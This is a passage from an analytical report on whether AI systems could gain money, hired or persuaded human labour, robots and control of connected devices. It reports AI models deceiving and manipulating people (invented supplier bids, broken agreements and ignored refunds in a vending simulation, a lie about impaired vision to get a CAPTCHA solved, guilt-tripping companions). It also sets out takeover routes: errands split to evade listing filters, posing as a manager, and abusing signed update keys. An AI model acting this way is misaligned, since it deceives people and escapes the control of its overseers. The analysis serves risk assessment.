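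The results are much better in software. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and that the figure doubles roughly every 3.6 months. An agent that can do three days of programming on its own could probably sell that work. But time horizons don't carry over to other kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety found that on its freelance projects, agents did no worse on jobs that took people longer. They couldn't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they took only minutes to make some digital art that takes a person hours.

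### When an agent could pay for itself

An agent can survive on its own earnings if its hourly income is higher than its hourly computing cost. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra worked for 7.9 hours on 30 Android programming tasks at a cost of $376, or about $48 an hour, according to Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026). Android Developers reported that in November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 70.7 hours and cost $1,575, or about $22 an hour. Sonnet solved 12 of the tasks on average and Astra solved about eight, so each solved task cost $131 with Sonnet and $45 with Astra. An agent that lives on its earnings has to cover the cost per solved task, because clients don't pay for failed attempts.

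Suppose an agent attempts a freelance job that pays *V*, the client accepts the result with probability *p*, and the computing costs *C* either way. The average profit per attempt is *pV* − *C*. With Fable 5's acceptance rate of 15.8% and the average project value of $633, the expected income is about $100 per project. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. An agent that spent all of it each time would lose about $50 per project and would need an acceptance rate of 24% to break even.

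A single new model could close that gap. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on programming with the web framework Ruby on Rails and found that Fable 5.1 did slightly better than Fable 5 for about half the cost ($75 rather than $146 for 63 attempts). If the cost of freelance projects fell by as much, the break-even rate would drop to about 12%, which Fable 5 already exceeds. But this calculation assumes that jobs keep coming. A freelancer whose clients reject five jobs out of six soon has terrible reviews, and the platform might close the account. Taking only the jobs it does well would help the agent, but those are also the jobs that clients can most easily give to a chatbot.

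Suppose an agent gets past this and works around the clock, charging $25 an hour while its computing costs $20, for a profit of $5 an hour. If a new copy needs $2,000 to cover its first 100 hours, before any client pays, the agent can save that in 400 hours. The copy starts earning 100 hours later, so the number of agents doubles about every three weeks. After 14 doublings, in less than ten months, there would be 16,384 agents charging a total of $3.6 billion a year. But clients spent only about $4 billion in 2024 on all of Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms.

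### Why the surplus shrinks

The agents would run into trouble long before that. Copies of one agent have the same skills and bid for the same jobs, and each is better off working for $21 an hour than sitting idle, so their competition could push the going rate down. If it fell by a fifth, from $25 to $20, the agents would have no money left to pay for new copies.

Rival models make this worse. Kryukov and Petrov found that Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 solved the same number of tasks, 58 of 63, but Opus 5 cost $120 and Fable 5.1 cost $75. An agent using Fable 5.1 could profitably charge $100 for that work, while an agent using Opus 5 would lose money at that price. The agent using Opus 5 could switch models, but so could its competitors. Clients can also avoid the agent's margin by renting the model directly, which may be why Andon Labs required its 15 businesses to offer something a customer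 couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

In Vending-Bench, Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it had the simulated market to itself. TechFeed reported that in a July round against other models, it finished with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. It earned this partly by inventing bids from suppliers, breaking agreements with its rivals and ignoring customers who were owed refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In a real market, some of those customers would have asked their banks for the money back.

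Human freelancers already face some of this pressure. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of about 2.3 million Upwork contracts from 2021 to early 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the work most exposed to AI. A freelancer's education, work history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, and price became a better one. That makes it easier for an unknown AI agent to find work, but harder for it to earn much. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) that the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in the year to early 2026, while the average income per contract fell 13%. However, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

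An agent could keep its surplus if it had something its competitors lacked, such as a trusted brand or a better model than the public can rent. An AI company has the best chance of this, since it can run its newest models on its own hardware at cost. Theft and gifts also avoid the problem of competition, because neither requires customers. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media. Its admirers sent it cryptocurrency that was soon worth more than a million dollars on paper, although the chatbot's human creator controlled the wallet.

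### What the money would buy

Agents have so far earned tiny amounts compared with the cost of anything that would give an AI system much influence. The table compares some large sums with what the hypothetical agent would earn at $5 an hour, working nonstop and without competition.

| What the money pays for | Cost | Agents needed to earn it in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Luna's starting budget for the San Francisco shop | $100,000 | 2 to 3 |
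| Hyundai's electric car factory in Georgia | $7.6 billion | about 174,000 |
| Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 | $44 billion | about 1 million |
| US federal spending in fiscal year 2025 | $7 trillion | about 160 million |

Some kinds of influence cost less. Leading the Future, a political group funded by the AI industry, raised $125 million in 2025 to spend on American elections. About 2,900 such agents could earn that much in a year. The Bybit thieves took as much in one operation as 34,000 agents would earn in a year. A company can also borrow money, or gain control of another firm by buying only part of it. For an AI system that wanted influence quickly, stealing or borrowing would be far more effective than freelancing, although lenders would ask who controls the borrower and a theft would attract police attention.

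Money also takes time to turn into machinery. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were expected to spend more than $650 billion on AI capacity in 2026, according to AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmark* (2026). But nearly half of the American data centers planned for the year had been delayed or canceled, partly because large electrical transformers took more than three years to arrive. People are supplying this money, so no agent has to earn it. If a company let an AI system decide how to spend 1% of a budget that size, the system would direct $6.5 billion, as much as 148,000 of the hypothetical agents would earn in a year.

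## Can AI systems get people to do physical work for them?

An AI agent can pay a mechanic to bolt a steel bracket onto a pump, or persuade the mechanic to do it, perhaps by posing as the factory's manager. The factory may also already let software assign repair jobs, so the agent can add the bracket to the day's work list and the mechanic will fit it without wondering who put it there. Pay, persuasion and authority delegated by an employer differ in how much an AI system can get people to do, and for how long.

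### Hiring strangers on RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people. An agent can search profiles by skill and location, post a job, and pay through escrow, where the site holds the money until the requester approves the work. Agents connect through an ordinary programming interface or the Model Context Protocol. Within two weeks the site reported 539,000 registered workers.

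*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 listings publicly visible on February 20. The median price was $25 per worker. Account identifiers showed that 204 listings came through the website and 99 (32.7%) through interfaces meant for software.

The use of a programmatic channel does not prove that an AI system decided to hire anybody. A person can write a short script that posts listings, or ask a chatbot to draft one and approve it before it goes out. Mehta and Deshkumar did find signs of automation. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, and some listings told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer. But an ordinary script could produce both signs. The count could also be too low, because an agent that operates a web browser looks like a human visitor. *The AI Criminal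 Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes a listing that asked for somebody to meet "my human David" outside a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. An AI agent may well have written the listing, but the request probably came from David.

Some listings sought help with fraud or deception, including fake accounts, impersonation, paid social media engagement and information about particular places or people. Humans appear to have posted some of these by hand. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 listings, only one of which was harmless. The site did not seem to use even basic checks like these, although a careful poster could get around them by rewording the job.

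A later count suggests that humans do most of the hiring. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, studied 779 listings from May 31. The site labeled 676 of them (87%) as posted by humans and 72, from only 20 display names, as posted by an agent or bot. The founder, Alexander Liteplo, told El País that "most listings are posted by humans who run or use agents" (Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*). However, the labels are poor evidence because users or the site choose them and nobody can check them. In February, all 99 programmatic listings were labeled "human", so the 87% doesn't show that agents' share had fallen since then.

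It is also unclear how much work people have done through the site. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers earned nothing in two days. He offered to work for $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him, and he then applied for jobs himself. An agent called Adi offered $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. He took a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each, but the contact changed the meeting point while he was in a cab and then told him that the flyers weren't ready.

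Rogers's experience fits the February data. The 303 listings had room for 12,049 workers, and requesters had filled less than 3% of those places. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no worker hired. According to Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI tools, the German newspaper Die Zeit reported that a researcher had downloaded the site's internal data and found no completed bookings, and that more than 400,000 of 500,000 profiles were duplicates. Some people have been paid since then. Pérez Colomé describes a job in Porto that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles outside the city hall, and one in Budapest that paid $70 for holding a sign, ordered by a human artist, that said "An AI hired me for this job".

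By December the home page of RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles but gave no figure for completed jobs. Profiles are free to create, so their number is weak evidence of how many people would turn up for work, and even weaker evidence of how many agents want to hire them. *RentAHuman*, the company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. Part of that may have come from the workers, since Die Zeit found that some were paying $10 a month for a verified profile.

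Still, the typical listing in February attracted 29 applications. The site seems to have plenty of people willing to work for an unknown employer, but too few requesters with a real job and the money to pay for it. Agents can also hire people elsewhere. Krook points out that an agent with a login and a credit card can use Fiverr or Upwork, and the agent Luna found two shop workers through ordinary job advertisements. The site's poor record is therefore weak evidence that AI systems can't hire people.

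Checking the work is harder than ordering it. An agent can't go and see whether somebody has watered a tree, so it has to rely on the evidence the worker sends. YeckehZaare found that 37% of the May listings asked for photos, 27% for video and 31% for proof of the worker's identity. Image generators have made photos easier to fake, and demanding much stronger proof may deter honest workers.

### Divided tasks and liability

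A worker can refuse a job that looks wrong, but an AI agent could divide a harmful plan into errands that each look harmless. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, gives the example of an agent trying to learn someone's daily routine by asking several strangers to note one ordinary fact each. Only the agent and whoever instructed it see all the facts together. A filter that checks listings one at a time would pass them all. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, therefore argues that filters have to consider combinations of tasks.

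Even without AI, people have gotten others to do physical work while hiding its purpose from them. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, and most of them did not know they were helping build an atomic bomb. In 2017, two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said they thought they were taking part in a prank show. Malaysian prosecutors dropped the murder charge against one and accepted a plea to a lesser charge from the other.

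Both cases needed much more than a list of errands. The Manhattan Project had a government's guards, secrecy laws and thousands of managers. The men who recruited the two women had met them in person and rehearsed the prank with them. When many tasks have to fit together, somebody usually has to be there to deal with problems, and that person learns more about the plan. Each extra worker is also another possible witness. If 50 workers each have a 2% chance of reporting something odd, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. But one report may not lead anywhere unless an investigator can connect it to the other errands. That is fairly easy if all the jobs are in one company's database and much harder if the agent has spread them across ten companies.

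When someone tricks an innocent person into committing a crime, the law generally treats the trickster as the offender. Krook asks what happens when the trickster is an AI agent, which cannot have criminal intent. If a user told the agent to commit the crime, there is still a guilty human. The case is harder when the agent received a lawful goal and chose a criminal way to reach it. The workers didn't know they were committing a crime, the user didn't ask for one, and the developer may not have been able to predict it. If the user is anonymous or several agents worked together, it is even harder to trace who intended what.

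Krook proposes holding users and hired workers strictly liable, without proof of intent, where the risk is common knowledge. Knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards would be a separate offense, and developers would be liable for public harm and systemic risks. Strict liability would give workers a reason to ask what a job is for, but it could punish the people who had the least information.

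JURIST also discusses who owes the worker money. In most of the United States, it is whoever uses the software, though that person may be hard to find. The worker might also count as an employee. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their work so tightly. An AI agent that specifies every step controls the work even more tightly. In January 2026, an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers.

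### Persuasion and attachment

An AI system without money could try to persuade people to work for free. Controlled experiments show that chatbots can change opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. On average, a conversation moved people's agreement with a statement by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. The paper estimated that a model optimized for persuasion could move it by about 16 points. Among participants contacted again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

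*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) compared GPT-4 with human debaters in an experiment with 900 people. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved toward its position were 81% higher than with a human debater. If a human debater succeeded 30% of the time, for example, GPT-4 would succeed about 44% of the time. Today's models may well be more persuasive than GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

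But agreeing with a statement takes almost no effort, while physical help takes time and may be risky. During a long project, the helper also has many chances to have doubts, and friends or an employer have many chances to interfere. In a small experiment by Derek Cormier and colleagues in 2013, people had to rename computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes. Twelve of 14 continued to the end when a human experimenter told them to, compared with 6 of 13 when the instructions came from a small humanoid robot. Nearly half is a lot for such a dull job, but this was a lab experiment that lasted little more than an hour.

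An AI system may find that lying to people works better than winning an argument with them. In a test OpenAI reported in 2023, researchers helped GPT-4 hire a worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have impaired vision, and the worker solved the puzzle. A lie like this can get someone to do one small job, but it is harder to keep up when the worker wants to meet their employer.

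Emotional attachment might produce more lasting loyalty. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and found that those who used it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) found that when people said goodbye to a chatbot, manipulative replies such as guilt trips increased the number of messages they sent afterward by up to 14 times, though sending a message takes little effort.

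Some evidence suggests that users who are attached to a model will make an effort on its behalf. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. The protests did not depend on GPT-4o organizing them. OpenAI withdrew the model again in February 2026, despite more protests.

Jaswant Singh Chail was arrested in 2021 in the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a companion on the chatbot app Replika about the plan, and it replied, "That's very wise." According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. But Chail was mentally ill and brought the plan to the chatbot. The case shows that a chatbot can encourage someone who already wants to do something terrible, which is very different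 from recruiting an ordinary person and directing them for months.

An AI system that talks to millions of people might need help only from the few who would do almost anything it asked. If one user in 100,000 were like this, a chatbot with 100 million users would have 1,000 such helpers. They could do a great deal of damage, especially if they already had access to something important. They would be much less useful for running a steel mill, because they would live in different places and few of them would know how to run one.

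### Taking orders at work

Employers can give an AI system a workforce that already comes to work and expects instructions, which neither paying strangers nor charming people through a chatbot provides. Software already directs much of this work. In an OECD survey published in 2025, 90% of American firms used at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, although many such tools are simple. A warehouse worker who follows a scanner's directions from shelf to shelf has no particular reason to notice if a more capable AI system starts choosing the route.

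In a 1986 book, which JURIST discusses, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined an extreme case in which a company gradually replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back its own stock until it has no owners. Outsiders would hardly notice the change. A real company would probably keep its human workers for much longer than its human managers, since software can write a schedule more easily than it can unload a truck.

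Delegated authority is probably the most effective of the three ways to get sustained physical work done. The company supplies the wages, tools, training and insurance, and workers have already agreed to follow reasonable instructions. But the company's owners can revoke the AI system's authority, and a supervisor who receives a bizarre order can call them. An AI manager would therefore have the most freedom when its orders resembled normal business and the owners liked the results.

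### Could AI direction raise output tenfold?

If AI systems directed most manual workers, those workers might also produce much more. *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold before robots replaced human labor. They imagine workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones while an AI system watches, advises each of them and coordinates whole projects. The estimate multiplies three gains: a factor of about 2 from more productive workers, about 3 from better-run organizations and about 2 from office workers moving into manual jobs. The product is 12, which they round to 10. They call their work a rough research note, and there is some reason to doubt each number.

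The first factor assumes that AI advice could bring average workers close to the level of the best. Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, according to the studies Forethought cites. But some of that lead comes from strength, dexterity and years of practice, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson et al., 2025) found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of about 5,000 customer support agents by 15% on average. Beginners gained the most, and the best agents gained little. The study tested an early assistant, but in a job unusually well suited to on-screen advice.

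The threefold gain from better organization rests on the finding that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Top firms often also have better machines, locations and workers, so part of this gain is already counted in the first factor. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested management more directly in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), in which consultants gave free advice to Indian textile plants. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. An AI manager might do far better than the consultants, especially if it could also coordinate suppliers, but it would still have to use the plants' existing looms.

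If AI took office workers' jobs, those workers could plausibly double the manual workforce in a rich country, though many would be unfit for heavy work or would refuse it. Output would not double unless the amount of equipment did too. In a standard economic model where output is proportional to labor to the power of 0.6, doubling the number of workers without adding machinery multiplies output by 2⁰·⁶, or about 1.5.

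Multiplying the two measured gains by this last figure gives 1.15 × 1.17 × 1.5, or about 2. This estimate is probably too low for very capable AI, since the experiments tested much weaker help. Forethought also expects that AI direction could take people beyond today's best human performance. But a tenfold increase would be extraordinary. American industrial production only roughly doubled between 1939 and 1943, even though the government was directing a war economy, building new factories and drawing on millions of unemployed people. Even a doubling would matter a great deal to a country or company that achieved it before its rivals, and it would need no advance in robotics.

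All of this output would depend on people who can stop working. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days, demanding higher pay and protection against automation, and their employers promised them a 62% raise over six years. An AI manager could also offer strikers more money, but that would be less likely to work if they had stopped because they had found out what they were helping to build.

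## How many robots are there, and what can they do?

An AI system that controlled enough capable robots would need much less cooperation from people, who can refuse to work. The world has millions of robots, but nearly all of them can do only one kind of job.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, publishes the standard counts of robots. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that about 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. Most industrial robots are mechanical arms that stay in one place and weld, assemble or move parts along a path an engineer has programmed.

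IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. Nearly half of them move goods, for example in warehouses. Suppliers also sold 34.2 million consumer robots, mainly household machines such as robot vacuum cleaners. Actual sales are probably higher, because IFR counts only the 238 suppliers in its sample.

Driverless taxis are much rarer. Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 2,500 cars in November 2025, and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide each had roughly 1,000 around the end of that year. Drones are far more common. China had about 2.2 million registered drones at the end of 2024, and Ukraine made about as many that year for its war with Russia, though human pilots steer most of those.

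### Counting humanoid robots

A humanoid robot is a general-purpose robot with a roughly human shape, built to work in places and with tools made for people. The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipped in 2025 (Chan, 2026, *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*). Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installed that year (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*). The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000, but it left out robots shorter than 140 centimeters, including one of the most popular models, the G1 from the Chinese company Unitree.

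Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary too. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

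The counts agree much more closely on who makes the robots. Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, shipped about three quarters of the total in the first half of 2026, so a software update from either could reach a large share of the world's humanoids. Most of the robots also stay in China, which accounted for more than 85% of demand, according to Smart Analytics Global.

The two firms seem to disagree about how many humanoids do commercial work. Smart Analytics Global classifies more than 70% of shipments as "industrial and commercial". Counterpoint puts more than 60% in entertainment, performance, research and training-data production, 19% in customer service, 13% in manufacturing, and 5% in warehousing and logistics.

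By Counterpoint's figures, about 4,000 of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to factories and warehouses. By the other firm's figures, more than 13,000 went to industrial or commercial users, which is a broader category. This difference in categories probably explains much of the gap. A robot that a rental company sends to dance at a mall opening earns money, so it could count as commercial, but Counterpoint would put it under entertainment. A manufacturer might also buy a robot only to record data for training other robots.

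The lower figure better indicates how many humanoids do a factory worker's job, and even that may be too high. In September 2026, IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said that carmakers were running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026).

### How an instruction becomes a movement

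An ordinary factory arm can repeat its path to within a fraction of a millimeter, but it may miss a part that somebody has moved. Newer robots can adjust because they use cameras and learned software, which usually has at least two parts. A large general model, similar to the one behind a chatbot, uses the instruction and the camera images to select the next step, such as picking up a cup. A smaller, faster neural network turns that step into joint movements and keeps correcting them as new images arrive.

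The American company Figure introduced a system of this kind, called Helix, for its humanoids in February 2025. The larger network updates its output seven to nine times a second, and the smaller one updates the robot's movements 200 times a second. In January 2026 Figure added a third network that coordinates balance and movement across the whole body 1,000 times a second.

Developers train the fast network largely by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task many times, often with a headset and hand controllers, and the network learns to predict the person's next movement. Some developers then let the robot practice and reward it for succeeding. Even after a company has sold a robot, a person may steer it remotely (teleoperation) when it gets stuck. IFR reports that most current uses of humanoids are specialized and often require teleoperation.

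This division of labor makes robots easier for AI agents to use. An agent can send the fast network an instruction in ordinary words without knowing anything about the motors. The agent still has to choose sensible instructions. Andon Labs tested this ability in October 2025 by having language models direct a robot vacuum cleaner through office errands, including delivering butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks on average, while people directing the same robot completed 95%. Those models are now more than a year old, and today's would probably do better.

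### Tests with unfamiliar objects and homes

A robot that works well in its own laboratory often fails elsewhere, so the most informative tests use new rooms and new objects. *Robot Utility Models* (Etukuru et al., 2024) tested robots on opening doors and drawers and picking up napkins and bags in places that were new to them. The robots succeeded on 74% of first attempts. Success rose to 90% when a language model checked the result and triggered a retry after a failure.

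Other controllers did worse in independent tests. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco robot software company, released a general controller that anyone can download. University of Pennsylvania researchers tested it in more than 300 trials in their own laboratory, and it succeeded at simple tasks only 20% to 50% of the time (*Evaluating π0 in the Wild*, 2025).

Physical Intelligence has reported better results with newer controllers. In April 2025 it tested a robot on cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. After training in about 100 other homes, the controller did nearly as well as one that had trained in the test homes. In November 2025 the company reported that a later version had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

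Long chores are harder because errors add up. If a robot succeeds at each step 95% of the time and a chore has 20 steps, it completes the whole chore about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If it notices each failure and can retry the step once, it completes the chore about 95% of the time, as long as the failed attempts don't break anything. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition with 50 long household tasks, the winning team earned only 26% of the available points, even though the homes were simulated and nothing could wear out.

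Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from companies describing their own robots. In January, Figure showed a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without anyone controlling it. The video showed that the robot could do the whole task, but not how often it would succeed in an unfamiliar kitchen.

AgiBot claimed a 100% success rate for robots that separate good products from faulty ones in a factory, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The first workstation took about four months to start up, and each later copy took one to two weeks. That is useful automation, but a new human worker can usually learn such a job in a day or two. Speed is a problem too. The founder of UBTech, another large Chinese robot maker, said that humanoids in Chinese factories were "only half as efficient as humans", according to MERICS,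 a German institute that studies China.

Some famous demonstrations depended more on a person's skill than on the robot's. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoids mixed with guests and served drinks while people helped control them remotely. A year later, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home. The Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern reported that a human operator had controlled everything she saw it do. In Beijing, a customer of a robot cleaning service recently watched the robot sort her shoes, but Chan reports that a human cleaner came with it.

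### Is the problem the brain or the body?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about what holds humanoid robots back. Cotra leans toward thinking that the intelligence controlling them is the bigger bottleneck, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. If Cotra is right, better software could quickly make existing robots much more useful, whereas Lee's view implies that somebody has to design and build better robots first.

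Teleoperation can test this, because a person controls the robot while its body stays the same. Surgeons have used robotic instruments for more than two decades to cut and stitch inside patients, mostly with hardly any sense of touch through them. That suggests a skilled controller can do a great deal with limited hands, although a surgical robot can cost around $2 million and works in a carefully prepared room. NEO did less well, taking five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher with a person in control. The headset and the connection may have caused some of that delay, so the test probably understates what the body could do with a good controller on board.

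Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that humanoid robots need to learn from touch to become dexterous. He points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while developers train humanoids mostly on videos and recorded movements, which contain almost no information about touch. In one experiment he describes, a person took about seven seconds to pick up and light a match, and about four times as long after an anesthetic numbed their fingertips.

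That experiment shows how much touch helps, but the person with numb fingers still lit the match. A robot might also make up for poor touch with other sensors, just as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to compensate for cameras that are worse than human eyes. Brooks's argument is therefore stronger for fast, delicate work, such as threading cables through a machine, than for moving boxes.

Lee puts more weight on energy, wear and repair. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might need repairs after a few days and run for an hour or two on a battery. Unitree's G1 runs for about two hours on a charge. If a robot's elbow motor wears out every week, the robot may cost more than it earns, however good its software is.

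Figure's test at a BMW factory in South Carolina gives some support to both sides. The company reported in November 2025 that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours there and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts, so they lasted much longer than a few days. But the forearm, which packs many motors and wires into a small space, failed most often, and 1,250 hours is only about seven months of full-time work for one person.

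Lee also points out that a factory seldom needs a humanoid. A cheaper, sturdier arm can often do 90% of a task if a person sets a box of parts beside it. He accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs, perhaps after people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. Cotra asks whether good robot hands don't exist because nobody knows how to make them or because nobody has had enough reason to pay for them. Intelligence seems to be the main limit on what a robot can do in a few minutes, while hardware matters more for whether it can keep doing it all year at a reasonable cost.

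### From a working prototype to a common machine

Self-driving cars had a great advantage over humanoids because the car itself was already reliable and cheap. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. In 2015 it gave its first ride on public roads with nobody at the controls, and in 2020 it opened a fully driverless service to the general public in parts of the Phoenix area. This took 11 years mainly because the software had to handle rare situations safely. Lee recalls that about ten years ago Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly, but that nobody could predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix.

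Growth was much faster after that. Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 400,000 a week in February 2026, doubling about every seven months. Its fleet was still much smaller than New York's 13,587 licensed yellow cabs. Even with the driving largely solved, Waymo had to buy cars, build depots and get permission city by city.

Starship's delivery robots are simpler. They are boxes on wheels that carry food along the sidewalk at about four miles an hour. When Lee saw them at George Mason University about six years ago, they worked so well that he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but in October 2025, 11 years after its founding, it had only about 2,700 robots. Lee suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits slowed its growth, since he doesn't think the robots needed any major breakthrough in hardware.

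Robots can spread faster where one company controls the whole building. Amazon bought the warehouse robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 and had a million robots by July 2025. It could design its warehouses around them and didn't need a city's permission to run them. Humanoids would have some of the same advantages in factories and data centers, but not in homes or on streets.

### Humanoids and the world's manual workers

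Counterpoint's counts for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 add up to about 54,000 humanoids. The number in use is probably lower, because some have broken down or are in storage. About 3.6 billion people have jobs, according to the International Labour Organization, and around half of them work in farming or in industry, which includes mining and construction. Some of those 1.8 billion people work at desks, but many service workers do manual jobs too. There is roughly one humanoid for every 33,000 manual workers.

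Even if all those humanoids did factory work, they would replace few people. A robot working at half a human's speed, but for 20 hours a day instead of eight, would do the work of 1.25 people. All 54,000 would do the work of about 67,500 people, roughly a third of the 200,000 that Foxconn's iPhone factory in Zhengzhou has employed at its busiest times.

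## Could robots and consumer devices in use become a means of control?

The humanoid robots sold so far could replace few workers. But an AI system might still benefit from controlling many machines at once, even if it only made them stop, listen or relay internet traffic. Cars, phones and smart-home devices matter here as much as robots, and people already own billions of them.

The owner of a robot or consumer device usually shares control of it with the maker. Once the owner has connected it to the internet and opened an account, the device regularly contacts the maker's servers to report its condition and check for new software. A well-designed device installs an update only if it carries a digital signature made with the maker's secret key. This prevents others from installing their own updates, but anyone who holds the key can change the software on every device of that model. An AI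 system could gain control through these updates, by operating many devices itself, by hacking into them, by watching people through them, or by becoming too useful to switch off.

### Updates from the maker

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States to add warnings to their driver-assistance system, which it did through a wireless update. To use such updates against owners, an AI system would need access to the signing key and the update servers, or it would need to write code for the manufacturer that careless reviewers approved. It would then control every connected device of that model, including any off button that works through software.

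One maker has already abused its position in this way. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) describes a botnet, a network of secretly controlled devices, made up of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. Google concluded that the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong had infected the boxes itself. The malware got past Google's security requirements by loading only when a buyer first switched the box on. Videostrong then sold access to criminals, who used the boxes for advertising fraud and rented out their owners' internet connections. The same malware was also found in karaoke machines and telehealth devices. Zorz's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026) reports that the hidden access was in the firmware, the built-in software that starts a device, so owners could not remove it by deleting an app.

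This path can fail because an update sent to everyone also reaches people who might examine it. For example, Hollywood's trade association and the security company Synthient bought popular TV boxes and took them apart. Careful makers also send an update to a few devices first. The security company CrowdStrike skipped this step in July 2024 with an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download a fix, and technicians had to repair them by hand. An attack that disables machines can therefore take longer to undo than one that uses them.

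### One AI model in many machines

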